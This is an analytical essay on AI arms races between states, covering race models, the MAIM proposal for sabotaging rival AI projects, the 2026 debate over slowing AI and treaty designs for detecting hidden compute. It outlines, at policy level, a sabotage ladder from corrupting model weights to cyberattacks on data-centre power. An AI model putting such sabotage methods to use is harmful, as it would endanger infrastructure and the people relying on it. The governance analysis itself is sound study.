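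These cases are consistent with the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it and give only one for each situation. States also have other reasons to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including alliances, access to civilian technology and fear of punishment. The missile case does suggest that a government shouldn't rely on a bluff to discourage its rival.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, with three levels of risk. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If governments react in the same way, an estimate that suggests a country is falling behind could lead it to take more risks, even when losing the race would be safe. A game between individuals is weak evidence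 about governments, which have advisers, budgets and more time.

### The transparency problem

A government that wants to calm its rival could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most negotiations fail over this step, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* adds that information collected to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

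The two demands can rule out any agreement. Suppose two states will each sign only if monitoring has at least a 60 percent chance of finding a violation within a year, and if a surprise attack using the information would destroy no more than a fifth of their chips. Counting chips at the border exposes nothing but finds only 20 percent of violations. Inspections inside every data centre find 70 percent but would let an attacker destroy half the chips. The states could agree only on some other method that met both conditions, and there may not be one.

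Coe and Vaynman support their theory with evidence from arms control negotiations, including those between the superpowers in the Cold War. They also show in an appendix that their main results still hold if both sides may arm, not only one. So the theory has more support than the race models do, although it isn't about AI.

Satellites can already see the largest AI data centres, so their locations are probably a small part of the problem. Inspectors inside might learn more sensitive things, such as which military units use a model, how a company trains it or where its network is weak. Vaynman and Volpe call AI an arms control "dead zone", because checking it would mean looking into states' military and economic secrets. A state may therefore refuse inspection only to protect ordinary secrets, but a nervous rival could easily raise its estimate in response.

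### Sabotage on suspicion

A government that fears a hidden project could try to destroy it instead of racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the United States and China are already close to a standoff based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reason that a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could either lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and because every state knows this, none should make a serious attempt.

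The proposal includes a ladder of attacks. It starts with spying, then moves to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights or making chips fail more often. Next are open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then missiles, and finally threats against other targets. The researchers think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want each side to understand the ladder in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also advise governments to build data centres far from cities.

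A state should expect an attack, they write, "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The risk of attack therefore depends on rivals' estimates, especially that of the most alarmed rival. If each of three rivals had an independent 10 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a project had crossed the line, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 27 percent.

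Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that MAIM has an observability problem, because states can deter a dangerous project only if they can tell when one is under way. They could miss a real project, in which case the threat of sabotage would not deter it, or they could mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project and attack it.

Parts of the original proposal address this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres. They think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from a service for ordinary customers. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

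Large sites are hard to hide, but MIRI's work on scattered ones suggests that satellites would miss a project spread over many small buildings. The ease of spying on companies is also weak evidence that a state could spy on a military laboratory that uses neither Slack nor iPhones. Inspections would help most, but the transparency problem is acute here because the inspectors would be helping a state that has openly threatened to sabotage the site. A defender of MAIM could answer that deterrence doesn't need perfect observation, because a state that is unsure of its rival's limit may stay well away from it. That works only if leaders react to uncertainty by holding back instead of hiding their work better.

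Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives cover to secret sabotage. The same uncertainty may lead a laboratory to blame a foreign government for a run that failed because of a software fault, and to retaliate.

An inflated estimate could turn such a standoff into an attack without any new evidence. Suppose a government won't tolerate a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e or more. It rates the harm from letting one finish at 100 and the harm from attacking, including the risk of escalation, at 20. If an attack would certainly work, the government should attack only when it thinks the probability of such a project is above 20 percent. If, for illustration, we treat Epoch's estimate for all smuggled chips as if it described a single project, the probability of 1.5 million or more is about 6 percent, so the government waits. Now suppose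 an office mistakes the 90th percentile, 1.3 million, for the median and assumes the same relative spread. The estimated probability rises to nearly 40 percent, so under the same rule the government attacks.

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even if a disarming first strike using AI is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is about to achieve one could lead a state to attack. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If leaders believed him, they would have less reason to attack out of that fear.

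History offers some support for the fear of preventive attack, but inflated estimates are not the only cause. Iraq is the clearest example of a high estimate helping to make the case for an invasion. But Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025 even though inspectors had accurate figures for Iranian enriched uranium. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. No state has publicly admitted attacking a rival's AI project to stop it, so MAIM rests on reasoning and on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

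### The quarrel over slowing down

These arguments became practical on September 12, 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators first work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies then coordinate, and that democracies finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously how hard verification is.

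Amodei's essay also warned that the United States and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

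Many people fear that China would secretly carry on during any slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same argument against a voluntary halt in 2025, writing that without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and continue. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) formalizes this argument with an economic model of competing firms. In the model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if its rivals did. But if firms can't observe well whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will stop first.

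Beijing took the essay as a threat. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back others. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of models that others were using as weapons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the essay in general terms without commenting on its demands about China.

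This is close to a textbook security dilemma. Amodei sees a lead held by democracies as a safeguard, while Beijing sees it as containment. Export controls may make the dilemma harder to resolve. Analysts can count legal chip sales fairly well but smuggled chips very poorly, so if controls drive Chinese buyers to smugglers, American estimates become less certain. But the controls also reduce the total number of chips China gets, which is their purpose.

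Anthropic has argued separately that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". The race models partly support this, since two states that are far apart have less reason to cut corners. But that result depends on moderate enmity, and the models start with the gap already in place, so they leave out what the weaker side does while the stronger one is opening it. In the reaction model, a government that seeks a commanding lead has a high *a*, which speeds up the race unless its rival accepts second place. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks of Amodei's essay how China would react if the United States gained such an advantage. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but calls the case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

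Others argued that a US slowdown would slow China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reasons that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. Distillation does happen, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought a slowdown need not end the Western lead because China was too far behind.

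The opposing view is that underestimating a rival is the greater danger. President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and the commentator Leavy sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). The best historical support for this view is probably the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, followed by the low American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s. As far as is publicly known, neither underestimate led to a military defeat, but that is limited reassurance if a hidden AI project could win a decisive advantage.

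The main claims in the dispute have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| China would carry on in secret if the United States slowed down | A model of firms that can't observe each other, and the Soviet biological weapons precedent; no public evidence of such a project |
| A Chinese lead would be a grave danger | Mostly assertion about how an AI lead becomes military power |
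| A commanding American lead is safer than a close race | Race models, if enmity is moderate |
| Seeking that lead would provoke China | The reaction model, mixed Cold War history and Beijing's own statements |
| Slowing American companies would also slow China | A known mechanism of unknown size |
| Underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating it | Historical errors in both directions, and a judgement about costs |

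*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence, concludes that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. If both countries are moderately unsure, a pause is rational in more situations, because neither can count on winning a race. A pause is also rational in more situations if the winner's advantage is smaller. Public claims that the winner will take everything could therefore make a pause harder to agree on, even when they are meant to argue for caution.

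A government can guard against underestimating its rival without feeding a race if it chooses measures that don't threaten anyone. Repairing old software in power stations protects them from a hidden Chinese model and gives Beijing no reason to build more chips. More satellite images would also do little harm, as long as they don't look like preparation for an attack. But a larger secret training programme based on the same 90th-percentile estimate would be a real threat to Beijing.

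## How can agreements allow for what cannot be seen?

A government that wants its rival to hold back too needs an agreement, but inspectors would never find everything. Negotiators therefore have to decide, openly or by default, how much hidden activity to tolerate. A full answer would give the size of project that could go unnoticed, the chance of missing it, and how long it might take to find. The IAEA comes close with its aim of detecting, within a month, the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Governments have not agreed on equivalent figures for AI.

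### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the inspecting country a chance to spy.

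As an invented example, suppose instruments picked up 100 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. With three inspections, they would have a 3 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret nuclear test, rising to 7 percent with seven inspections. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one site would be about 27 percent with three inspections and 53 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could not say, however, which of these chances was good enough.

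The talks did not produce a full ban. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspections. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons.

People also used technical doubts for political ends. A state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but success depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces the method left. Opponents of a full ban assumed that cheating this way would be easy, and supporters assumed it would be hard. Daley expects the same quarrel over limits on AI training, where opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement was unverifiable. Some of their objections will be right. MIRI, for example, had to close a gap in its own draft treaty.

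Daley also describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, opponents in the other country use the added doubt to demand stricter checks, and this makes the first state more afraid of spying. He suggests designing monitoring to show whether a state complied without revealing a site's other secrets, and to let the inspected state check what information left the site. He calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

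### Keeping the limits low

An agreement can tolerate hidden activity by setting its limits so low that a hidden project would have very little to work with. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance.

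Under MIRI's proposed agreement, owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI later added a limit on the group's total memory, because scattered groups of chips could otherwise train larger models together. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

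Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Training methods will probably also improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a more capable model than it does now. They accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

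The low limits would not keep a hidden project below the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP. A member of MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would be missing from the register. If those chips were well connected and ran at 30 percent of their top speed, they would perform between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is 23 to 1,200 times the legal limit, and the top of the range is more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to fall as they wear out and thinks it would probably be too low to matter much, but says this is hard to predict.

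Better methods could make those chips more dangerous every year, so the draft restricts research too. MIRI estimates that chip limits alone would block only about a third of such research, since developers can develop many innovations on a few chips. Blocking the rest would depend on measures such as interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside former AI laboratories. MIRI does not yet have a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict.

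### Where detection gives out

Lower limits also mean more sites to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines which parts of an agreement would fail first if a dangerous model needed less and less compute. It divides enforcement into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips within the system, and finding chips that are already hidden.

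They expect the first two to remain possible at much lower limits. Inspectors can switch off a site they can't verify, and few factories make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites shrink:

| Size of site | What it looks like from outside | Known data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, about 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 |
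| 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere in between |
| 100 H100e | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The sample was small, and the threshold of 10,000 H100e comes from this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also think outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner tried to conceal it.

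MIRI's registration limit of 16 H100e is far below the size of site that satellites can find. Its draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. Inspectors could visit 4 percent of sites if a country had 500 worth checking, but only 0.2 percent if it had 10,000. They would have to rely mostly on informants and sales records.

Falling compute needs could make the problem urgent even under looser limits. If methods improved threefold a year, the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 would drop below 10,000 H100e in less than three years. Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous model would need. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban large runs, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

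### Letting the declared stock grow

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, instead allows declared compute to grow under inspection, so that any hidden stock makes up a shrinking share of the total. If a hidden project had 0.75 percent of the world's compute when the deal began, and the declared stock then grew a hundredfold, the project's share would fall to about 0.0075 percent. According to a defence of the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, even a very competent hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

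Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the declared stock of compute could become a danger if the deal failed. Under the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while research into better methods stays restricted. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and a day or less if it failed in 2040.

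The plan's supporters answer that each side's newest computers would be where the other side could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would expect to lose them. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". This deterrent requires leaders to recognise a breach and order an attack within days, perhaps while the other government was denying it.

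Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of the deal breaking down or being badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent. Davidson's objection therefore concerns something they consider quite likely, though a weakened deal need not mean an open race. A member of the AI Futures Project has acknowledged that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would address the objection and be easier to enforce.

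MIRI's design would also leave some capacity to resume training, since it lets owners keep their chips and run existing models. But the treaty's governing council could cap yearly chip production to prevent any country from building up a stock to use after withdrawing.

| | Low limits (MIRI) | Large declared stock (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|
| Why a hidden project should fail | It has too few chips to build a dangerous model | It has too small a share of the chips to overtake the others |
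| What 100,000 hidden H100e could mean | A 90-day run about 230 times over the legal limit | 0.05 percent of the scenario's 200 million |
| If the deal collapses | Countries race with a limited stock | Countries race with a vastly larger stock |

The choice depends partly on which danger a government fears. If it fears that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, it needs to know whether a hidden project can build one at all, and the project's small share of the world's chips is only limited reassurance. If it fears that a rival will dominate everyone else, that share matters a great deal, and low limits could make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable.

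A weaker agreement would tolerate more hidden training. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no limit on their size. A hidden run would then deprive the other side of some warning, but the declared runs could be just as large. He thinks both countries might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could be decisive, the leading country would have little reason to join.

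### When the inspectors can't get in

Negotiators can also decide in advance what happens if monitoring fails. This matters in cases like Iran's, where estimates of enriched uranium still start from figures for June 2025. Four kinds of rule would help.

**Early declaration.** MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to register its chips, including locations and serial numbers, and requires updates at least every 90 days. An early count gives later estimates a starting point. It also matters because, if all new chips are tracked, any hidden ones must come from the stock that existed at the start. MIRI considered registering the largest sites within ten days and smaller ones later, which would suit inspectors' capacity but give owners more time to hide chips. Declarations have good precedents. Navies listed their large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States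 and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear forces under the START I treaty of 1991.

**A treaty could set a default figure for each side to assume about the other's stock if it loses access.** Suppose the last count was 1 million H100e and the agreed assumption was growth of 30,000 a month. After a year without inspections, the default would be 1.36 million. If the country could add 50,000 a month, shutting inspectors out would let it hide 240,000 more than the default. If it could add only 10,000 a month, the default would be 240,000 too high, and the other side might build more in response. The default would be a planning assumption, so analysts should keep their own best estimate beside it.

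A default figure for a whole country's AI chips would be new, but it has partial precedents. New START counted one warhead per heavy bomber, which gave both sides an agreed number in place of a disputed one. MIRI's draft would count broken or retired chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a country couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap. The draft also requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify, but somebody still has to confirm that they are off.

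**Responses can be matched to confidence.** A mild, reversible response needs less evidence than a drastic one. A treaty could call for written questions when the probability of a breach reached 10 percent, closer monitoring at 25 percent, suspended trade privileges at 50 percent and sanctions at 90 percent. Suppose analysts put the probability at 10 percent and ask to inspect a site, and the country refuses. If a cheating country would refuse 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 30 percent, the probability rises to 25 percent, which would justify closer monitoring but not sanctions. A second refusal would raise it to 50 percent only if it were independent of the first, and it might not be, because the same ordinary secrets could explain both.

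Existing treaties have graded responses but don't attach such percentages to them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must answer a request for clarification within ten days, and its council can recommend sanctions and take a case to the United Nations. MIRI's draft allows five days, after which its council could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which could include a pre-emptive attack. Daley suggests responding with closer inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets. He cautions that discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

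Any such scale needs somebody to decide which step applies. A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to do. MIRI's draft has a procedure, but it has a serious weakness. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of the whole council, at first just the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A suspected country has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries keep gathering their own intelligence and by giving them all the information the treaty body collects.

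**Share technical findings.** Governments can test monitoring methods together before they agree on limits. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI needs a much faster version, with national teams testing what each method can detect, how quickly it works and what secrets it could reveal. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides publish the conclusions and margins of error while protecting the methods. If both sides had already tested how often a sensor misses a training run, opponents would find it harder to reopen the question during the final negotiations.

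| Rule | Precedent | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early declaration | Strong: naval, nuclear and chemical treaties | Proposed |
| Default figure after lost access | Partial: New START's rule for bombers | Partly proposed, for retired chips |
| Graded responses | Strong for the steps, none for tying them to stated probabilities | Steps proposed, percentages only an illustration |
| Shared technical findings | Strong, but it took two decades | Proposed |

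The draft's writers caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically and practically possible, and doesn't prove that it would work for AI.

### What one government can do alone

A government can improve its estimates before its rival signs an agreement. In August 2026 IFP recommended that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and what they use it for. IFP compared this to how the agencies track nuclear material in support of IAEA investigations. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain.

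According to IFP, technical checks on declared data centres are useful only if a government is confident that no large undeclared ones exist. IFP adds that a deal may become urgent before the new technology for checking compliance is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. It says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology. IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for such research. In that project, the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 test ban.

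Some of this monitoring would worry a rival less than the rest. Washington can check the sales records of American chip companies to learn how many chips have left its control, without sending anyone into a Chinese building. A precise map of Chinese data centres would also improve the estimate, but an air force could use it to choose targets. IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, partly to extend the American lead, so Beijing may doubt that the monitoring serves a different purpose. MIRI's draft would protect monitoring done from outside a country by forbidding each side to interfere with it or deliberately conceal things, a promise borrowed from older nuclear treaties.

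MIRI raises the possibility of a "shadow project", in which supervised researchers would use only as many chips as a hidden project might have, to see how capable an AI they could build. This could narrow estimates of the hidden project's capabilities, which counting chips can't do. But the researchers might build what the treaty forbids, and MIRI's writer is undecided about the idea. If one government ran a shadow project alone and in secret, its rival could not tell it from a hidden project.

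Defences can let a government tolerate more hidden activity. IFP argues that better protection against cyberattacks and epidemics could raise the level of AI capability at which anyone would need to slow development. Analysts would learn nothing new about a hidden model from such protection, but the government could tolerate larger errors in their estimates of it.
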